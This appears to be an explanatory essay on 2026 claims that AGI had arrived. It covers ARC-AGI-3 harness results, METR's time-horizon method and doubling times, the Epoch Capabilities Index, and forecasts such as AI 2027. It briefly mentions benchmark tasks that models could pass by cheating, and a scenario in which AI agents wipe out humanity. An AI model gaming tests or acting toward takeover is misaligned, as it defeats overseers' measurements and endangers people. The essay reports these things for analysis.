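The news study supports the specific worry that models fail to detect when their answers may be wrong. Some of the reply's other evidence is weaker. It cites a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that forecast was published in 2025, before the current models existed. It also describes AI's mathematical successes as rapid recombination of known techniques, sometimes on problems that are merely obscure. That was a fair description of some results in early 2026, but it doesn't fit the Riemann Hypothesis. Experiments can test the reply's central claim that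 models are brittle in unfamiliar situations, and ARC-AGI-3 is one attempt to do so.

Some critics think the question itself is flawed. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the Comment, objects that Chen and his colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as interchangeable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that AGI's builders would need to model. This kind of argument is strongest if AGI means reproducing a human mind, and weaker against Chen's definition, which requires only that a system do the tasks, by whatever means.

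### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he closed the briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. But he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

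Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said AGI might have arrived with the previous model, or might arrive with Astra or the next one. A definite test would distinguish these three models, so his uncertainty suggests that he was describing a general impression of progress. That impression may be well informed, since he sees the models before anyone outside OpenAI does.

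Huang followed with a post on 6 September. He congratulated OpenAI and cited the pace of its models' progress over four years, as well as the Nvidia hardware on which it had trained Astra (The Free Press Journal). He had also said in March that AGI existed, when the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed an unusual test for it: whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of a billion dollars (Fortune, 2026). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang didn't mention this test in September. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that such a company remains hypothetical until someone builds one with an AI model.

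Between the two announcements, Huang told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone and that it had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot. The second remark removes most of the term's meaning, since a system that has arrived only for certain tasks is not general. But it explains how he can announce AGI and still reject the more dramatic ideas associated with it. In July, he told Axios (2026) that the prospect of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". Huang seems to see AGI as a useful product that runs on many chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, by contrast, called for extreme caution on the day of Huang's post.

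Marcus answered Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, and accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question by corporate decree. The investment firm Sequoia had also declared that AGI had arrived, in an essay that year called "2026: This is AGI".

Financial markets give no sign that investors expect an economic transformation. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that such an expectation would show up in the real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to the real rate. If investors expected growth of ten per cent a year, real rates would be near ten per cent, and they are far lower. He also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi,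 which found that long-term US government bond yields fell slightly, on average, around major model releases. This evidence about investors' expectations does little to settle whether AGI exists in Chen's sense, because a program could have the abilities of an educated adult and still spread too slowly, or cost too much, to transform growth.

### ARC-AGI-3

After Astra's release, people shared its score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small puzzle games. The games come with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by taking actions and seeing what changes, then plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

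The ARC Prize Foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games before it launched the test. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished. A player who needs fewer actions has learned more from each one. Efficiency matters to the foundation because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chen's Comment does not count efficient learning, the core of this definition, as part of general intelligence.

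ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a set of scores for each of two harnesses, both from the test's Semi-Private set of games. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
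| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference comes from what each harness carries over between requests. A game takes many requests, and a language model keeps nothing from one to the next unless the harness supplies it. The Standard harness supplies only the notes that the model wrote. Astra's notes were good, with a compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the order of planned moves. But it lost any reasoning it left out of the notes and had to work that part out again. The Provider Adapter returns the model's hidden reasoning with the next request. It also uses compaction, which shortens the older parts of a long conversation so that the model can keep using them.

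Before Astra came out, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) described how retaining reasoning and turning on compaction helped OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises the bottom row of the table, where Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" beats Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. At "none", the model should have had little hidden reasoning to carry over, so much of the gain in that row probably came from the fuller record of the game. ARC Prize gives results only for the two features together, so their separate effects are unknown.

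The same article corrects The Next Web's own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's figure comes from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still about eight times Sol's score. The harness alone can't explain Astra's near-perfect result, because OpenAI's settings tripled Sol's scores, which would raise 7.8 per cent to only about 23.

The 99.9 per cent is a fair measure of what Astra can do as part of a complete system. The adapter lets Astra remember its earlier thinking, as the human players could, and neither of its features gives the model any information about the games. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same plain interface. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

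With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. This result answers part of the objection from Quattrociocchi and his colleagues, since a system that only repeated familiar patterns should have needed many more tries in games whose rules nobody had explained.

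ARC Prize nevertheless says that neither score shows AGI. When it launched the test, it warned that even a perfect score would not be proof. Unlike most human work, the games have definite goals and right answers, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A low score would have shown that Astra lacked an ability that ordinary people have, but a high score doesn't show that it has all the others.

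### Astra and other proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, looked for those gaps a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The society therefore compared Astra's published results with a range of proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game, Nils Nilsson's proposal that a machine should be able to do the jobs people are paid for, and Steve Wozniak's suggestion that a robot should walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.

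The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers cannot explain. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence. The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer software, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

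The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, but a more capable, unreleased model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and verify it. Crediting Astra with the proof treats the best of OpenAI's work as the achievement of a single general system. Chen's argument carries a similar risk because it is about what "current LLMs" can do, when it should compare a single model with a single person.

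Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a stricter test of ten very different tasks, and said that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Roytburg's examples include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Forrester objects that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence. He is plainly right about the screenplay, since very few educated adults could write one. Mastering a video game is a more reasonable requirement. Astra's success with ARC-AGI-3's simple games makes it more likely that AI can do this, but does not show that it can handle a large commercial game.

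### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Much of this disagreement, like the one over "sparks" of AGI in 2023, would remain even if everyone agreed on exactly what Astra can do. Another test score would not change Maudlin's mind, because he thinks scores cannot settle whether a system is intelligent. Story and Chen could watch the same model at work and still disagree about whether general intelligence includes moving through the world. People could also still disagree about whether AGI must set its own goals, and whether to compare it with one person or with the whole range of human skills.

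Other parts of the dispute are factual, such as whether Astra can learn on the job. ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra can work out unfamiliar rules within a single game, but not whether it would be better at a job after six months than in its first week. The gap between the two harnesses suggests that the answer depends a good deal on the software that stores and retrieves what the model has learned, and engineers can improve that software without changing the model. An employer could find out by giving the system the same job for several months and comparing its early and late work.

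Reliability is also measurable, and small differences in it have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a job has twenty steps, a system gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the system completes the job correctly only about 54 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would succeed about 82 per cent of the time. At either rate, a system that detects and corrects its own mistakes would do better, so it matters whether models can detect their own uncertainty.

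The remaining question is how much of a job AI can finish without help. Halperin asked GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, a task that most people would find tedious but easy. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". This is one person's experience. Tests on real office work give better evidence, provided they measure the human time spent on instructions, checking and repairs as well as the share of tasks that AI completes.

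## How the task-length chart is made and what it shows

Much of the case that AGI is near rests on METR's chart, which plots each new AI model's time horizon against its release date. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a nonprofit of about thirty people in Berkeley, California, which split from another AI safety organisation in 2023. Most of its money comes from private philanthropies. AI companies give it no cash, but they do give it computing credits in return for its help with testing their models. Investors now study the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading, and AI companies try to beat one another's scores on it.

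Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR has since kept the basic method but changed the tasks. The original set, TH1, had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228, and on 20 November 2026 it added TH2, a group of much longer tasks.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

Most of the tasks come from software engineering and AI research. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of file names. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using only examples to work out the rules, takes about an hour. Rewriting a trading simulator to run many times faster on a graphics chip takes a full working day. Each task comes with instructions and a scoring rule, so METR can count every attempt as a success or a failure.

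METR then pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks. They earned extra for speed or success, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog post about the original paper. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean suits a scale on which going from one hour to two counts as much as going from two to four.

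When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR estimates how long a skilled person would need. This happens most often with long tasks, which are expensive to time. In TH1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The upper end of the chart, where the newest models are, therefore depends mainly on these estimates.

### Fitting a success curve

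METR runs each model on the tasks several times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The models in the original paper had no time limit and a generous allowance of text, so they failed only by submitting wrong answers. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, and t is how long the task takes a person. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is h, in the same unit as t. The slope β (beta) is positive and describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR knows t and whether each attempt succeeded, and finds the values of h and β that best fit those results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses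 50 per cent.

Suppose that a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. The formula gives these success rates:

| Human time for the task | β(log₂ h − log₂ t) | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

To find the 80 per cent horizon, set p to 0.8. The expression inside σ must then equal ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by β gives 2.31, which is the number of times the task has to halve in length:

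t = 60 / 2^2.31 ≈ 12 minutes.

So a model with a one-hour horizon is reliable, in this modest sense, only on tasks of up to about twelve minutes. On the same curve, its 99 per cent horizon is about 18 seconds, but METR has far too few tasks to check that figure.

The gap can be even wider for real models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on the TH1 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.4. With a β of 0.6, its 80 per cent horizon would have been nearly an hour. Some of the gap may come from the method, which fits a single slope to both short and long tasks. If a model improves only on the longest tasks, the whole curve becomes flatter, and the 80 per cent horizon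 can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this roughly true for most task lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder.

METR calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for each horizon by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample from its own tasks and runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the horizon. After doing this many times, it reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. A wide interval means that the horizon could have been quite different if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind.

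### What a time horizon does not mean

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take skilled people, not on how long an AI takes to do them or how long it can keep running. The agents that produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof ran for 88 hours, but their time horizon can't be inferred from that figure. To place the proof on METR's scale, someone would have to estimate how long skilled mathematicians would have needed, which is hard to do for a problem that none of them had solved.

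A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance of success on any particular task may be much higher or lower. One model might solve every two-hour task on half its attempts, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. They have the same horizon, but trying again would help only the first model. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person who is new to the project. A programmer who has maintained a program for years might make a change in ten minutes that would take an outsider two hours, so employees can't compare METR's hours directly with their own.

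The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. In 2025, METR applied the method to computer use that relies on sight, such as finding and clicking the right button, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar figures for the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long they would take a person. Between March and October 2026, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Drawing METR's curve through the middle of each range gives a 50 per cent horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This is a rough calculation from two points, and employees may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, but both horizons are far below METR's for the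 same year. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models, so the kind of work mattered at least as much as its length.

### Horizons from TH1 to TH1.1

METR built TH1.1 by adding 73 tasks to TH1, removing 15 and revising 53. Most of the tasks it removed or revised were confusing, badly scored or easy for a model to pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. The table gives five of the results, in minutes of human time, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

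| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent although the model was the same, which shows how much the choice of tasks matters. The new estimates mostly fall inside the old intervals, so changes this large were mostly within the uncertainty METR had reported. Opus 4.5's interval became much narrower because TH1.1 had more tasks that were hard enough to test it. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, according to its *Impact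 of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The January figures in the table are therefore probably a little high for the newest models.

METR also switched its testing software from Vivaria, its own system, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. To isolate the effect, METR ran five models on the same TH1 tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, but all the differences in horizons were small compared with the intervals. Opus 4.5, for example, got 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect. Three models that METR ran on the TH1.1 tasks got almost the same horizon with both. The change of software therefore had a much smaller effect than the choice of harness had on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

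Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. David Rein of METR warned readers that the result was "extremely noisy" and that they should take the warning literally. In May the best horizon reached about 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. None of METR's tasks at that stage was longer than 30 hours, and only a few were close to that length.

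### The doubling time

Finally, METR fits a trend to the separate horizons. It takes the models that were the best available when they came out, plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. For example, TH1.1 puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320 minutes. That is a 5.3-fold increase, or 2.4 doublings, so each doubling took about 113 days. METR's line uses all the leading models in the chosen period, so it is less sensitive to an error in any one of them than this two-model calculation.

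The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It began with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose horizon was two seconds. The January 2026 figures show how much the answer depends on the starting year and the tasks:

| Task set | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 165 days (129 to 211) | 109 days |
| TH1.1 | 196 days | 131 days (107 to 161) | 89 days |

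These doubling times imply very different yearly growth. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year. One that doubles every 131 days grows about 7-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

The change of tasks explains some of the faster growth. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those for the newest models rose. This made the line steeper by lowering its left end and raising its right end, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The TH1.1 figure since 2019 doesn't show the same effect because METR reused the old horizons for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

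But the doubling time also gets shorter as the starting year gets later, even if the tasks stay the same. This suggests that progress sped up around 2024. Lee's list of models shows the same thing. The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three and a half months. OpenAI describes o1 as its first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. This kind of reasoning is a plausible cause of the faster growth, but the chart alone can't confirm it. The shorter trends also depend on fewer models.

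METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's time horizon. If every task took humans twice as long as METR estimated, every horizon would double, and the trend line would move up without getting steeper. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*) tried several ways of handling uncertainty in the human times, and none changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. Errors that affect only long tasks would be more serious, because they would change the newest models' horizons but not GPT-4's.

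### The November 2026 update

By the autumn, the best models could complete too many of the TH1.1 tasks for METR to measure them well. In their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. Some of the tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and others were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The models remained weaker than people at tasks that need judgement.

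The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America. Timing people on them properly would be very expensive. If three people each tried thirty week-long tasks, they would need 3,600 hours, which is about two years of work for one person, and many of the attempts would fail. To find the models' limits, METR needs tasks that the models cannot complete, and those tasks are the most expensive to time. This is partly why the models have become harder to measure as they have improved.

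The Information, a technology news site, reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats both figures. A working week is about 40 hours, longer than any task in TH1.1, so METR could not have measured such a horizon properly without the new tasks.

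The horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for Astra in September. That is about 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. This fits the earlier results reasonably well, but it is weak confirmation because the interval for Opus 4.6 already included 40 hours.

Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The figure in the first paper was seven months, and four months is closer to the 131-day doubling time since 2023 in TH1.1. The November doubling time of about 110 days, or 3.6 months, implies progress at nearly twice the original rate. But much of that change had already happened by January, when METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 2.9 months. The November doubling time is longer than January's, so it is no evidence that progress accelerated further during 2026. It doesn't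 prove that progress slowed either, because the tasks and models are different.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's chart covers a narrow range of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines a model's results on many benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and reasoning as well as coding, into one score. Epoch's formula has the same shape as METR's. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

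σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all of these together from the models' scores. In METR's formula, log₂ h corresponds to capability and log₂ t to difficulty. The main difference is where the difficulty comes from. METR bases it on how long people take, while for Epoch a benchmark is hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it.

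This approach lets Epoch compare models that are years apart. A 2023 model may score almost nothing on a hard new benchmark, while a 2026 model gets nearly everything right on an old one. Models released between them have useful scores on both, which puts the two benchmarks on a common scale. But ECI points have no natural meaning. Epoch set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and nobody can convert a point into hours of work. People can still compare rates of change. If progress is steady, the ECI rises by a constant number of points per year and METR's doubling time stays constant, so an acceleration appears on either measure as a line that bends upwards.

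The ECI shows less sign of a recent acceleration in public models than the excitement about METR's chart suggests. When METR published its result for Mythos in May, many people took it as proof that AI had broken away from its earlier trend. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was not far off the existing ECI trend, citing a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam. Epoch puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points per year. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points per year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. That is about 17 per cent faster, though the two versions may not be exactly comparable. The same increase in pace would shorten a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 3.1 months, and METR's intervals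 are much too wide to detect that difference.

Anthropic's models show a much larger change. METR studied the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on a version of the index that Anthropic uses, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

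The result depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it, but that the internal models make this reading hard to defend. An earlier estimate, made without the newest internal models, was 1.7.

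A graph can reasonably include unreleased models, since a company's best system may be months ahead of anything the public can use, but it must date all models the same way. If it dates old models by their public release and new ones by when the company first had them, the new ones move to the left and the line looks too steep. Suppose that models improve by 14 points a year and that companies always release them three months after finishing them. A year of progress then takes only nine months on the graph, so the pace appears to be almost 19 points a year even though it hasn't changed. An error of that size would explain only part of an apparent doubling in pace.

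The ECI has broader coverage, but it doesn't measure whole jobs either. In November, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

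## The case for short timelines from the chart

Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who put the case for short timelines in one line: "Extrapolation of such trends suggests very short timelines." Hanania doubts it. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The time horizon of the best models has doubled at a fairly steady rate for years.
2. It will go on doubling at about that rate.
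3. At some time horizon, AI could automate AI research, or most of the work that people do remotely at a computer.

If all three are true, we can calculate a date. Automating AI research might start the intelligence explosion that Good described, and automating most remote work would meet several definitions of AGI.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon is H₀ today, doubles every d months and has to reach H₁, the wait in months is

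d × log₂(H₁/H₀).

Start from the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, and suppose that AI needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. That is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the recent rate, AI gets there in about 20 months, in the spring of 2028. At the original rate of seven months it takes about 40 months, until the start of 2030. Other requirements give other dates:

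| Required horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | 26 months | 51 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |

The argument's main strength is that the date it predicts depends little on the task length required or on errors in measuring today's horizon. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, so raising the requirement from one year to ten adds only a year. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in METR's human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the date by a little over four months. Even if METR's horizons were ten times too long, the date would be only a year later.

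The doubling time matters much more, because any change in it applies to every doubling still to come. If the recent rate lasts one more year and then falls back to seven months, the wait for a one-year horizon grows from 20 months to 28. Such a slowdown is plausible if companies sped up progress by putting a much larger share of their computing power into reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes), because they can't raise that share indefinitely.

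Requiring a higher success rate also makes the date later. Depending on how quickly success falls off with task length, a model's 80 per cent horizon may be five to eleven times shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. That gap amounts to 2.3 to 3.5 more doublings, so an AI that completes year-long tasks four times out of five would arrive 29 to 33 months from September 2026 at the faster rate. One of the original paper's main authors wrote, in a post that METR published nine months later, that tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to spot may need success rates above 98 per cent before automation is worthwhile. On the same curves, requiring 98 per cent would add two to three years at the faster rate. But nobody can check this, since the author estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths.

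### How long a horizon is enough

The same post expresses doubt that a horizon of months or years has a clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or that it can do the whole project alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so they can't show which.

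The requirement is arguably fairly low, because people rarely work for a year on one undivided task. A research project breaks into experiments, and each experiment into pieces of code, so a manager could divide a year's research among AI systems that each handle a month of it. But somebody would still have to divide the research well, which takes much of a senior researcher's skill, and a bad choice in the first month may not show until the sixth.

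The METR author points out that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

### Growth that speeds up

Some forecasters think that extending a straight line on the logarithmic chart is too cautious. An AI that could do any task a skilled person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, because its success rate would not fall to a half at any task length. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate is always finite. So if such an AI ever arrives, the line must first bend upwards as growth becomes superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

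There are also practical reasons to expect the doublings to get shorter. A programmer who can complete a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, because both mostly require planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may take more new skills than going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks. If AI speeds up AI research, that would also shorten the doublings.

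The METR author calls the argument about infinite horizons a good one, but it has a gap, because people also fail at many long projects. If skilled people complete only half of the projects that should take ten years, an AI that equalled them would have a ten-year horizon. The argument also shows only that growth must steepen at some time before such an AI appears. That steepening could have begun already or could begin ten years from now.

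The timing matters a great deal. Let the first doubling take d months, and let each later one take r times as long as the one before, where r is less than 1. The time for infinitely many doublings is

d + dr + dr² + … = d / (1 − r).

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, r is 0.9 and the horizon becomes infinite after 4/0.1 = 40 months. If each takes 5 per cent less, it becomes infinite after 80 months. If every doubling takes four months, it never becomes infinite. The next table starts all three cases at 40 hours.

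| Months from now | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 5% less | Each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 320 hours | 360 hours | 420 hours |
| 24 | 2,600 hours | 5,000 hours | 17,000 hours |
| 36 | 20,000 hours | 130,000 hours | 150 million hours |

After a year, the fastest case is only about 30 per cent ahead of the slowest. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was far wider than that, so a single measurement could not distinguish the three. By the time the difference is obvious, the horizon in the fastest case is longer than a human career. Past data don't settle the matter either, because the faster growth since 2024 could be the start of an upward curve or a single change to a steeper straight line. According to the METR author, changing one forecasting model's parameter for this curvature can move its date for automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

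### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

That model belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group in Berkeley. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Four years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said the post read like a garbled but basically reasonable history of those years. After writing the post, Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI. He left in 2024 and started the project to write a sequel. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an outstanding record.

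The sequel, "AI 2027", came out in April 2025. In the scenario, AI agents take over coding and AI research during 2027 and build ever more capable successors. In one of the two endings, they wipe out humanity by mid-2030. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance referred to it in an interview, while Marcus called it a work of fiction. "AI 2027" presented that year as one possibility, but many readers took it as a prediction.

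The project later built a mathematical model of AI progress. It tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power that goes into AI with improvements in how efficiently programs use it. To predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, the forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute it would require. An AI reaches this level when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. At first the forecasters set the requirement from METR's chart, by choosing a time horizon that seemed long enough.

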